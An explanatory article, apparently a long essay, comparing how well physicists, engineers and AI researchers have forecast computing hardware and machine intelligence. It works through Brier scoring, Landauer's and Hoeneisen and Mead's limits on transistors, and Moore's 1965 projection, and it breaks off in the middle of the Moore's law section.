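# Which disciplines have forecast computing hardware and machine intelligence accurately

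## Who forecasts computing, and how their forecasts can be scored

Forecasts of computing are claims about how small, fast, cheap or capable computers will become. Scientists and engineers have made them since the first electronic computers began operating in the 1940s. Some concern hardware, such as the size of its parts, the number that fit in a machine and the energy they use. Others concern artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do tasks that require people to think. A few of the hardware forecasts stayed close to the truth for decades, while several well-known AI forecasts missed by a generation or more. One profession may forecast better than another, but the professions asked different questions and used different methods, so comparing them takes care.

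Most hardware forecasts concern the transistor, a tiny electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon, that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Feature size is the smallest dimension that a chip-making process can pattern. Reducing it lets manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area, so forecasts of feature size and transistor count are closely tied.

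### What each profession asked

Physicists asked what computing hardware could physically do. By the 1960s manufacturers were making devices smaller and packing more onto each chip, and Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, wanted to know how small a device could be and still work, and what to do about the heat. *Robert W. Keyes* (Nathan, 2012), a memorial by a former member of his group, describes him as a leading practitioner of a subdiscipline known as "Limits". His IBM colleague Rolf Landauer had gone further and looked for a limit that would apply to any device. *Rolf Landauer* (Keyes, 2001) recounts his 1961 proposal that each logical step gives off a minimum of heat, of the order of kT (the temperature T times a constant of nature, k), and that this happens when the machine discards information. A limit of this kind rules out some machines but gives no date for the others and leaves open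 whether anyone will build them.

Engineers forecast what the industry would build and when. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Computer scientists tried to predict what machines would be able to do. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces this and many other early predictions to their original sources. Simon could point to working programs, but he had no law of nature or long series of measurements from which to calculate a date.

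### Four kinds of forecast and their scores

A limit is a bound, such as a minimum energy or size. A device that beats the bound refutes it. If the forecaster also meant the number as an estimate of where progress would stop, a grader can divide the predicted stopping point by the actual one. For example, a predicted smallest feature of 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) is off by a factor of ten if the actual one is 20. A bound that engineers have never come near has hardly been tested. The basis for the limit also matters. Keyes, writing in the *IEEE Journal of Solid-State Circuits*, separated limits based on physical theory and the properties of materials, such as the difficulty of removing heat, from limits based on experience, such as many designers' finding that the parts of a system need a great deal of wiring between them. Keyes thought that even many of the physical limits would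 relax if circuits ran at low temperature, so a fair grader has to check the conditions a limit assumes as well as the number.

A rate is a speed of change, such as a doubling every two years. The usual score is again the ratio of the predicted quantity to the actual one, because these quantities grow by multiplication. If a forecaster predicts ten million transistors on a chip in a given year and the industry manages five million, the forecast is off by a factor of two. If the true doubling time is two years, the forecaster predicted ten million two years too early. Small errors in a rate grow quickly. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

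The score for a forecast date is the number of years it was early or late. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, so his forecast was thirty years early. If the forecast date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the score is a minimum that grows by one each year.

Forecasters also publish lists of predictions, which people commonly grade by hit rate, the share that came true. Hit rate is a weak measure on its own because it ignores how confident the forecaster was. As Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, getting half right is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each prediction but a good one for someone who claimed only even odds. In most of the long-range exercises he examined, forecasters gave little or no indication of their confidence.

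The remedy is to state a probability, and the standard score for probabilities comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to misreport their beliefs for a better score. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

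An engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that a factory will start making a new generation of chip by December. If she forecasts 70%, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she forecast 100% instead, her expected score would be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and if she forecast 50%, she would score 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so she does best by forecasting what she believes. The same holds for any belief, because if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. The p(1 − p) term comes from uncertainty in the event itself, which a forecaster's skill cannot remove.

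Brier tried his score on ten real forecasts of rain. His original scale ran from 0 to 2, so halving his figures makes them comparable with modern ones. On the modern scale, the ten forecasts score just under 0.10. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the Weather Bureau's forecasters could evidently tell when rain was more likely.

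Scores this small are hard to interpret, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) suggests taking the square root. It reports a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 for superforecasters (people chosen for a proven record of accuracy across many subjects) on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems. The square root is about 0.29, which is what someone would score by giving a 71% probability to everything that happens and 29% to everything that does not. This does not mean that the superforecasters got 71% of the questions right.

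### Training, job and method

"A physicist's forecast" can mean that the forecaster studied physics, works as a physicist, or derived the forecast from physical laws. For Moore, these three criteria give different answers. He had a doctorate in chemistry, so classifying forecasts by degree would credit his to chemists. But he ran an engineering laboratory, and he made his forecast by drawing a line through five data points, a method not specific to any profession.

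Keyes is harder to classify than his doctorate, job and best-known method, all in physics, would suggest. In a 1962 funding request, he promised the US Army Signal Corps that his group would build a semiconductor laser before the end of the year. Nathan recalls that Keyes's group and others succeeded toward the end of that year. This was an engineer's kind of forecast, about something his own group was building. A forecaster in that position can work to make the date come true, which nobody can do when estimating a law of nature.

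The table below gives all three for fifteen people whose forecasts come up often in histories of the subject. The job listed is the one each person held when he made his best-known forecasts.

| Forecaster | Training | Job | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Mathematics | Mathematician at Manchester University's computing laboratory | Judgement, with an estimate of the memory needed |
| Rolf Landauer | Physics | Researcher at IBM | Derivation from thermodynamics |
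| Robert Keyes | Physics | Researcher at IBM | Derivation from the physics of devices and materials |
| Douglas Engelbart | Electrical engineering | Researcher at Stanford Research Institute | Analysis of how devices behave as they shrink |
| Gordon Moore | Chemistry | Director of research and development at Fairchild | Trend extrapolation |
| Carver Mead | Electrical engineering | Professor at the California Institute of Technology | Derivation from the physics of transistors |
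| Herbert Simon | Political science | Professor at Carnegie Institute of Technology | Judgement, from programs he helped to write |
| Marvin Minsky | Mathematics | AI researcher and professor at MIT | Judgement |
| James Lighthill | Mathematics | Professor of mathematics at Cambridge | Review of published research |
| Hubert Dreyfus | Philosophy | Philosophy teacher at MIT and consultant to the RAND Corporation | Philosophical argument |
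| Hans Moravec | Computer science | Roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University | Extrapolation of computing power to an estimate of the brain's |
| Ray Kurzweil | Computer science and literature | Inventor and entrepreneur | Trend extrapolation |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics | Physics professor working with the AI company OpenAI | Formulas fitted to experiments on neural networks |
| Dario Amodei | Physics | Chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Judgement, from trends in AI capability |
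| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy (graduate study) | Head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Trend extrapolation and written scenarios |

Only Moravec and Kurzweil studied computer science, partly because hardly any university offered a degree in it before the 1960s. Simon and Minsky worked as computer scientists but had degrees in other fields. Grouping forecasters by degree also puts together people with very different views or methods. The philosophers are Dreyfus, the most prominent early critic of AI, and Kokotajlo, who has forecast its arrival sooner than most. Of the four physicists, Landauer and Keyes derived limits, while Kaplan and Amodei worked from measurements of AI systems.

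Sorting the fifteen by method makes more sense, but method overlaps with subject. Everyone in the table who derived an answer from physical laws was forecasting hardware, and everyone who relied on judgement was forecasting machine intelligence. If the derivations turn out more accurate, the reason could be the method or the subject. People have applied trend extrapolation to both subjects, so it offers the cleanest comparison between them.

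### Traps in comparing professions

Famous forecasts are a biased sample because people remember the predictions that came strikingly true or failed badly, and writers choose among those. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible cite only a few successes or failures. Searching deliberately for forecasts does not entirely remove this bias. In an earlier study of 65 individual forecasts of AI, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who collected the forecasts worked with an institute that had ties to both the futurists and the website that carried most of the interviews, so they probably collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

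Sceptics may also publish fewer forecasts. Most early AI papers do not predict how fast the field would progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than Simon or Minsky did. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field lends some support to this, since 42% of them thought that computers with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. The most quoted computer scientists of that period were optimists, so their forecasts do not represent the views of the whole field.

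Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, because the expected score includes the term p(1 − p). A perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.05 on events that are each 95% likely. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. ForecastBench has adjusted its scores for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the adjusted score subtracts from each result an estimate of the question's difficulty, based on how all the forecasting methods did on it, and then adds back the average difficulty.

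That method works only where many forecasters face the same or overlapping questions, which Landauer and Simon never did. For historical forecasts, the best substitute is to compare the expert with a baseline. Muehlhauser proposes using either a simple poll of educated people at the time or a straight extension of the existing trend. If the baseline does as well as the expert, the question was easy or the expertise added little. Moore's forecast can be compared with an extended trend because counts of components existed before he made it, but nobody had a comparable series for thinking in 1957, when Simon made his forecasts.

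Finally, graders can score a vague forecast as either right or wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 long-range prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A grader might count a chess computer, or a program that does well only on IQ tests, or neither. He also quotes a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. Physicists and engineers mostly forecast quantities with units, so vagueness affects forecasts of machine intelligence far more often. A hostile grader can therefore score those forecasts lower than a friendly one would.

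A forecast with a precise date is still hard to score if the event is loosely defined. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. Muehlhauser, citing a standard history, notes that by 1986 a program called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring orders for computers. R1 was useful, so a generous grader could count the forecast as correct. But Good went on to describe a machine that, once good enough, could design an even better one, and R1 was nowhere close to that.

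## How physicists calculated the limits of computing hardware

To calculate a physical limit for hardware, a forecaster chooses a device, finds a physical effect that will stop it working as it shrinks, and solves for the smallest size at which it still works. Several effects could usually stop the device, so the forecaster repeats the calculation for each one and takes the largest size as the limit. That limit depends on the design, materials and voltage chosen at the start.

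A few limits follow from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics or relativity and apply to every computer. Nobody has refuted these limits, but real machines operate so far from them that engineers have learned little from them about when progress would slow.

### Limits on every computer

Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before, so the number of possible states falls from two to one. The cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means the surroundings absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

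Erasing one bit of information dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a computer scientist's review of how closely hardware could approach each known limit. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. The one way to avoid this limit is a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so need not erase anything. Markov cites superconducting circuits that dissipate less than kT ln 2 per operation, but they run at 4 degrees above absolute zero and apparently fail to scale to large sizes.

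Other universal limits concern speed. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum uncertainty and concluded that a kilogram of matter could process no more than about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, refined the argument in 2000. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

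In 2004 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit on computing for the whole universe. The universe's expansion is accelerating, which moves distant matter permanently out of reach, so any civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy and process only a finite amount of information.

Estimating when hardware would reach such bounds requires assuming a rate of progress, and the date depends heavily on that rate. Markov reports that Moore's law could continue for 150 years according to Lloyd's work and 600 according to Krauss's. A laptop in 2000 performed around 10¹⁰ operations per second, so reaching Lloyd's bound would take about 135 doublings, which is 135 years at one doubling a year or 270 years at one every two years.

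### The smallest transistor, calculated in 1971

*Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972) contains the most complete early calculation of the limits of a single kind of device. Carver Mead was an electrical engineer and Bruce Hoeneisen his doctoral student, so this well-known "physicist's limit" came from engineers using a physicist's method.

The physicists studied the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, the type used in nearly all chips today. Current flows between a source and a drain through a channel at the surface of the silicon. A gate sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer of silicon dioxide called the gate oxide. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and turns the transistor on. The channel length is the distance from source to drain.

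The silicon contains dopants, atoms of another element that manufacturers add to control its conductivity. Where the source and the drain meet the rest of the silicon, a depletion region forms, a layer without mobile charges that normally blocks current. Raising the voltage on the drain widens this layer. If the channel is too short, the depletion regions of the source and drain meet, and current flows even when the switch is off. Engineers call this punch-through. To avoid it, Hoeneisen and Mead set the shortest channel at twice the width W of the drain's depletion region:

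W = √(2ε(V + φ) / (qC))

Here V is the drain voltage, φ is the potential of about 1 volt that arises naturally at the junction, ε is the permittivity of silicon (a measure of how it responds to an electric field), q is the charge of an electron, and C is the number of dopant atoms per unit volume.

Adding dopants makes W smaller and allows a shorter channel. But a more heavily doped transistor needs a stronger electric field across the gate oxide to turn on. The oxide breaks down destructively somewhat above 6 million volts per centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead set the maximum field at half that, a choice they described as arbitrary, and calculated how much doping it permitted.

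Their worked example is an inverter, a circuit of two transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, running at 2 volts. The field limit gives an oxide 14 nanometres thick, and to suit that thickness they gave the first transistor, the driver, 2.7 × 10¹⁷ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre. With ε at 1.04 × 10⁻¹² farads per centimetre, V + φ at 3 volts and q at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, W² is 1.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. W is therefore 0.12 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the driver's shortest possible channel is 0.24 micrometres. The second transistor has 4 volts on its gate and needs lighter doping, so its channel must be at least 0.41 micrometres long. Their conclusion rounds this to 0.4, a tenth of the length of the shortest channels then in production.

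A lower voltage would allow smaller transistors, until the oxide became too thin. Below about 5 nanometres, electrons cross it by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Hoeneisen and Mead took 0.7 volts as the lowest supply for a transistor of minimum size, which corresponds to an oxide of that thickness and a driver channel of 150 nanometres. They also calculated an extreme case, with the heaviest usable doping and no applied voltage, which gave 20 nanometres.

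Hoeneisen and Mead then checked whether anything else would fail first as transistors shrank. Dopant atoms land at random, so two small transistors of the same design can contain different numbers of them. The smallest driver transistor had about 170 in the volume that affected its behavior, which they calculated was just enough to keep a chip of a million transistors within tolerance.

The amount of heat depended on the type of circuit. In one common type, both transistors of an inverter conduct at the same time for part of the cycle. Packed tightly, run at 2 volts and switched ten million times a second, these circuits would give off 2,000 watts per square centimetre, compared with 0.71 watts for circuits in which the two transistors never conduct together. Only the second type could be packed as densely as transistor size allowed, which was between 10⁷ and 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre.

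At the limit, a chip would hold about a thousand times as many transistors as manufacturers were then fitting on one. That number had doubled every year since 1958, so Hoeneisen and Mead expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade. They estimated that their calculated sizes were within a factor of two of the true limit and stressed that the limit applied only to MOS transistors "as we know them today", meaning flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide as the insulator.

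### How manufacturers passed each figure

The industry reached these densities later than predicted and then exceeded them. Memory chips passed 10⁷ transistors per square centimetre in the early 1990s, and processors did so in 1999. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 1.12 square centimetres, just above the top of the range. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion on 8.14 square centimetres, making it about a hundred times denser. The predicted date was too early mainly because it was based on too fast a growth rate. At one doubling every two years, the pace Moore projected from 1975, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years rather than ten.

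The calculated minimum channel length of 0.24 micrometres for a 2-volt transistor was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Processors with 0.25-micrometre features went on sale in 1997 and ran at about 2 volts, so the calculated limit was close to what manufacturers could achieve at that voltage. Manufacturers later made shorter channels partly by reducing the voltage, which the equation allows, and partly by giving up uniform doping. Sugano had pointed out in *Physical and Technological Limits in Size of Semiconductor Devices* (1975) that a lightly doped region at the drain would prevent punch-through, because the depletion region would then spread into the drain instead of across the channel.

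Manufacturers next went below the 5-nanometre minimum for oxide thickness. Hoeneisen and Mead had assumed that designers would not tolerate tunnelling current through the gate, but from the late 1990s manufacturers accepted some leakage in order to use thinner oxides. The University of Toronto's *Scaling down to Planck's length?* recounts that in 2004 researchers at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC demonstrated experimental transistors with oxides 1 nanometre thick and gates 5 nanometres long. Leakage eventually became too high for commercial chips, and in 2007 Intel switched to an insulator containing hafnium, which can be thicker than silicon dioxide while giving the gate the same control over the channel. Manufacturers then replaced the flat channel with a raised fin and wrapped the gate around it. Hoeneisen and Mead had listed both a flat channel and a silicon dioxide insulator as conditions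 for their limit.

Their voltage limit has lasted much longer. Markov notes that supply voltages fell for many years and then settled between 0.5 and 2 volts, a range that includes the 0.7-volt minimum of 1972. Temperature is part of the reason. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, explains that electrons in a semiconductor have a spread of energies set by the temperature, equivalent to 0.026 volts at room temperature, and a switch must raise its barrier by many times that amount to block nearly all of them. An ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts for each tenfold cut in current, and new materials and shapes have not changed this. Cutting the current 100,000-fold therefore takes at least 0.3 volts, and designers need additional voltage to turn the switch firmly on.

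The extreme figure of 20 nanometres also proved close, though with some luck. Gates in the most advanced commercial chips of the mid-2020s are roughly 15 nanometres long. Manufacturers reached that length by using fins and very lightly doped channels, whereas Hoeneisen and Mead had in mind a flat, heavily doped transistor.

### Earlier and later limits on devices

Ten years before Hoeneisen and Mead, two researchers at the electronics company RCA concluded that miniaturisation was nearly over. Wallmark and Marcus (1961) wrote in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* that for devices "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". In a fuller version, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, Wallmark and Marcus (1962) considered a computer with 100,000 components that should run for a month between failures,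 and found that each component had to be at least about 10 micrometres on a side. The active regions of many existing devices were only two to five times larger than that. A chart in Electronics World's *Microelectronics* (1963) used their limit as a ceiling for the whole field. But by 1971, according to Hoeneisen and Mead's figures, manufacturers were making channels about 4 micrometres long.

In 1962 Wallmark and Marcus identified the right problems: random variation in dopants, the resolution of manufacturing, heat, and cosmic rays. In 1975 engineers at Hughes blamed cosmic rays for unexplained switching in a communications satellite's circuits, and designers now add spare bits to memory so that a computer can detect and correct such errors. Wallmark and Marcus had suggested redundancy as a remedy. Their limit applied only to machines without it, as the word "nonredundant" in their title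 indicates, so it does not cover memory with spare bits.

Keyes worked on the subject for decades and became more cautious about it. His long review, *Physical limits in digital electronics* (Keyes, 1975), covered quantum mechanics, thermodynamics, heat removal and the properties of materials. He had to guess many unknown parameters to get numbers from the equations. Four years later, in *The evolution of digital electronics towards VLSI* (Keyes, 1979), he used an engineer's method and extrapolated technological trends to the end of the century.

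By 1992 Keyes was calling device limits "fragile" because they came from simple models of large, flat, evenly doped devices, which small transistors no longer resembled. He still thought some limits were durable, including one that Edward Johnson of RCA had argued for in 1965. Electrons in silicon have a maximum speed, and silicon can withstand only a certain electric field, so a transistor's voltage multiplied by its highest working frequency cannot exceed about 2 × 10¹¹ volts per second. Keyes wrote that no one had found a way around this limit in almost three decades. He also considered Hoeneisen and Mead's breakdown limit durable, but noted that silicon carbide would allow much thinner layers than silicon.

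Keyes made a scaling argument about heat. If a manufacturer halves every dimension of a circuit and keeps the voltage the same, each switching operation uses half as much energy, but four times as many devices fit into the same area. Heat per unit area therefore doubles, even if the circuit runs no faster.

Chips in large computers already produced 30 watts of heat per square centimetre, ten times the power density of a cooking surface. Researchers had removed 1,000 watts per square centimetre from a silicon chip in the laboratory, so Keyes judged that chips were not close to a cooling limit.

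He was right about the physics. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 86 watts per square centimetre, which is still far below the laboratory figure. Cost became a limit much earlier. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. In slides for IBM Research, Theis (2007) plotted leakage power beside switching power and marked where air cooling becomes expensive.

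Laszlo Kish, a physicist by training who worked at Texas A&M University, estimated when a different obstacle, thermal noise, could stop the growth. Heat makes the voltage on any capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is now the capacitance, so cutting the capacitance a hundredfold makes this noise ten times larger. Supply voltages were falling at the same time, which reduced the voltage difference between a 0 and a 1, and faster clocks created more chances per second for an error. A small change in voltage can turn such errors from negligible to intolerable, so Kish (2002), in *End of Moore's law*, warned that the growth could break abruptly within six to eight years, or earlier. Dumé (2002), in *Noise threatens Moore's Law*, reported that some other experts expected two more decades of growth.

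*Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?* (Kish and Li, 2005) repeated Kish's warning about noise and said Intel's failure with its 65-nanometre process was a sign of the problem. But Intel was selling 65-nanometre processors by January 2006. Kish had assumed that clock speeds would keep rising and voltages would keep falling, and heat halted both trends before noise became the limit.

In 2003 Victor Zhirnov and colleagues at the Semiconductor Research Corporation and Intel looked for the smallest switch that any electronic technology could provide, modelling it as an electron held behind an energy barrier. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar 2015) works through a calculation of this type, using Landauer's kT ln 2 as the energy E. Quantum uncertainty then gives a smallest size of ħ/√(2mE), where m is the electron's mass, or 1.5 nanometres, and a shortest switching time of 0.04 trillionths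 of a second. Switches of that size and speed, packed edge to edge, would give off 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun, so heat would stop designers long before size did. Refrigeration doesn't help in Kumar's model once the energy used for cooling is counted, which weakens Keyes's earlier hope for low temperatures.

James Meindl, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, assumed a more realistic transistor, with a gate on both sides of the channel. According to a summary in SpaceNews, his group arrived at channels about 10 nanometres long and oxides about 1 nanometre thick.

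| Forecaster | Training | Figure | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus | Engineering (Wallmark) | 10 micrometres | Too large by a factor of more than 500 |
| Hoeneisen and Mead | Electrical engineering (Mead) | 0.24 micrometres at 2 volts; 0.15 at 0.7 volts | First about right; second too large by a factor of ten |
| Keyes | Physics | No imminent cooling limit | Right on physics; cost limited clock speeds after 12 years |
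| Meindl | Electrical engineering | 10 nanometres | Unbroken in commercial chips, and close |
| Kish | Physics | End of Moore's law by 2008–2010 | Wrong: density kept rising |
| Zhirnov and colleagues | Applied physics (Zhirnov) | 1.5 nanometres | Commercial gates about ten times longer |
| Krauss and Starkman | Physics | 600 years | Untested |

The assumptions behind the estimates explain these results better than the forecasters' training, which explains little. Estimates that allowed for new transistor designs stayed accurate longer than those tied to existing designs.

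### Loose limits and tight limits

According to Markov's review, a limit that assumes little about the device leaves engineers little to change, but it is far from any real machine because it has to allow for every conceivable one. Assuming a specific material, shape and process can bring the limit close to current practice, but engineers can try to change each of those assumptions.

His clearest case is the diffraction limit in lithography, the process that prints patterns onto chips with light. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so it cannot be focused to a perfect point. The smallest spot is about λ/(2NA) wide, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Manufacturers used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and lenses with an NA of up to about 1.4, which gives a limit of 69 nanometres. They used the same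 lasers for the 45-nanometre generation and later ones down to 14 nanometres, although the formula implied that they could not print even 65-nanometre features.

Manufacturers printed chip features smaller than the diffraction limit seemed to allow by changing the mask, the stencil that carries the pattern. Software distorts the mask's edges so that the blurred image comes out in the intended shape. Manufacturers can also print a dense pattern in several exposures, with the lines of one falling between the lines of another. Markov concludes that some limits are "formulated to be broken", but these methods did not break the diffraction limit, which applies to the spacing of lines in a single exposure and not to the finished chip. The gap between the limit and the advertised size is also partly due to naming, because "14 nanometres" was the label of a process generation and most parts of the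 chip were larger. Since 2019 manufacturers have also used extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit itself.

Universal limits are occasionally tight enough to constrain real chips. Markov's example is a 1988 result by Fisher on parallel computing, which relies only on the finite speed of signals. In t steps, a processor on a flat chip can receive results only from processors within a distance proportional to t. There are about t² processors within that distance, and each has completed at most t steps, so together they have done at most about t³ steps. A task that takes 10¹² steps on one processor therefore needs at least around 10⁴ steps on a flat chip, however many processors it has. Stacking processors in three dimensions reduces this to about 10³. Designers run into this limit because a signal can no longer cross a whole chip within one clock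 cycle.

### How far hardware is from Landauer's limit

Nvidia's B200, an AI processor that data centres installed widely in 2025 and 2026, draws up to 1,000 watts and performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 150 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. That comparison is a little unfair, because a single arithmetic operation switches many gates. The most efficient logic gates use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, or 35,000 times the limit. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly two billion times the limit, so moving data wastes far more energy than logic does.

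Conventional switches could never reach Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. In Kumar's model, heat carries an electron over a barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT). At a height of kT ln 2 that probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. Ten billion switches operating a billion times a second each perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Keeping errors below one in 10²⁷ operations, or less than one a year, requires a barrier of about 62 kT, which is 90 times Landauer's limit. If a switch loses that much energy each time it operates, today's best gates use about 400 times their practical minimum energy.

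## How engineers projected the number of components on a chip

Physical limits do not give dates, so engineers who needed them measured how fast the number of components on a chip was growing and assumed that the growth would continue. This method is called trend extrapolation. Its best-known result is Moore's law, the projection that the number of components per chip doubles at a fixed interval. Gordon Moore set the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975.

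Gordon Moore's first forecast was twice the actual number of components after ten years. His second predicted a doubling every 24 months. The actual doubling time since then has been about 25 months, although that figure depends on which chips are counted. Over half a century, the difference has left the densest ordinary chips of 2025 and 2026 with between a third and a half of the components the 24-month rule predicts.

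### Engelbart's scaling argument

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1957. His early subjects there included the potential for miniaturising electronic devices, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. In 1960 he presented a paper on "the art of similitude" to a conference of circuit engineers, with Moore in the audience. Aircraft designers use similitude to predict from a small model in a wind tunnel how a full-size plane will fly. Properties such as weight and strength change by different amounts when size changes, so the designer must calculate each separately. Engelbart asked what would happen to electronic components as they shrank.

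If an engineer shrinks a circuit to a tenth of its size in every dimension, a hundred copies fit where one did before, and electrons have a tenth as far to travel, so the circuit can switch faster. A capacitor's capacity for charge depends on the area of its plates divided by the gap between them, so it falls to a tenth, and the circuit needs only a tenth of the charge to reach the same voltage. Most of these changes help, but the resistance of a wire rises tenfold, because it depends on the wire's length divided by its cross-section.

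*It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First* (New York Times, 2005) credits Engelbart with noticing this effect before Moore. Engelbart's argument gave manufacturers a reason to make components smaller, but nobody could use it to calculate how quickly components would shrink.

### A cost curve and five data points

Moore had a commercial reason to forecast rapid growth. His employer, Fairchild, sold integrated circuits, but many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), Moore first wrote the forecast as an internal document to encourage customers to use the newest technology in their computers.

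*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from cost. A chip's package cost far more than the silicon inside it, so putting twice as many components into one package nearly halved the cost per component. But one faulty component could ruin a chip, and adding components made a fault more likely. Beyond a certain number of components, the cost of discarded chips outweighed the saving on packages.

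A simple formula, which is not Moore's own, gives a curve of this shape. Let c be the cost of making one chip, N the number of components on it, and p the chance that any one component is faulty. The chip works with a probability of about e^(−pN), so each component on a working chip costs c × e^(pN) / N. That cost is lowest when N = 1/p. If one component in 50 is faulty, the lowest cost per component is 0.054c, on a chip with 50 components. It is 0.12c with 10 components and 0.13c with 150.

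Moore estimated in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970. In the simple formula, this increase requires cutting the share of faulty components from 2% to 0.1%. Moore saw no physical or chemical barrier to this and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed".

For the ten-year forecast, Moore plotted five points for components per chip on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. The earliest was a single transistor from 1959, counted as one component, or 2⁰. One of Fairchild's first integrated circuits had ten components (four transistors and six resistors), and the newest had 50 to 60. The points lay close to a line that doubled every year and reached 2⁶, or 64, in 1965. Ten more doublings gave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975, which he rounded to 65,000.

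His cost estimate for 1970 implied slower growth than this line. Going from 50 components to 1,000 takes 4.3 doublings, whereas the line shows five over the same period. Another five years at the slower pace would have given 20,000 components in 1975.

Moore also checked whether anyone could make such a chip. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He expected no trouble with heat, because every component on a flat chip is close to a surface that can be cooled.

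### Nine doublings, not ten

Accounts differ on how the forecast turned out. The Computer History Museum says advances had fulfilled Moore's projection by 1975. In the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015), Moore counts nine doublings over the decade instead of the projected ten.

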